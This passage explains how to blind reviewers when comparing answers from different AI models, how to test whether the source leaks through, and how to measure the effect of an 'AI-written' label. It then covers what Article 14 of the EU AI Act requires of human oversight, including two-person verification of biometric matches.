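Removing the names may not be enough to hide which model wrote each answer, because one model might write longer answers or use more headings and bullet points. The firm could have an editor put all the answers into the same format and style. That makes sense if the firm wants to compare ideas, but not if customers will read the originals, because clear writing is part of what makes an answer good. The editing could also change the content.

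The firm can check for leaks by asking reviewers to guess which model wrote each answer. Guessing at random, they would get about 50 of 100 right, and usually between 40 and 60. If they get 75 right, something has revealed the source. It may be the quality of the answers, since a reviewer who expects one model to be better will attribute the better answer to it. Asking for the guess after the rating keeps the question from influencing that rating.

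To measure the effect of a source label, researchers need to show the same text to different people and randomly label it "written by AI" or "written by a person". Comparing texts written by AI with texts written by people would mix the effect of the label with differences in the writing. The effect may depend on the task, since Howard and colleagues found almost no effect with pairs of faces.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

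Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't mention hiding scores, shuffling lists or recording a judgement before seeing the scores. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly and decide to disregard it. An employer could argue that training and an on-screen warning are enough, although recording recruiters' first judgements would give it better evidence of how they use the scores.

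The Article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. "Separately" suggests that the second person should form their own view, but the Article has no rule on whether either person may see the match score or the other's conclusion. These duties don't apply yet, so it isn't clear how regulators will interpret them.
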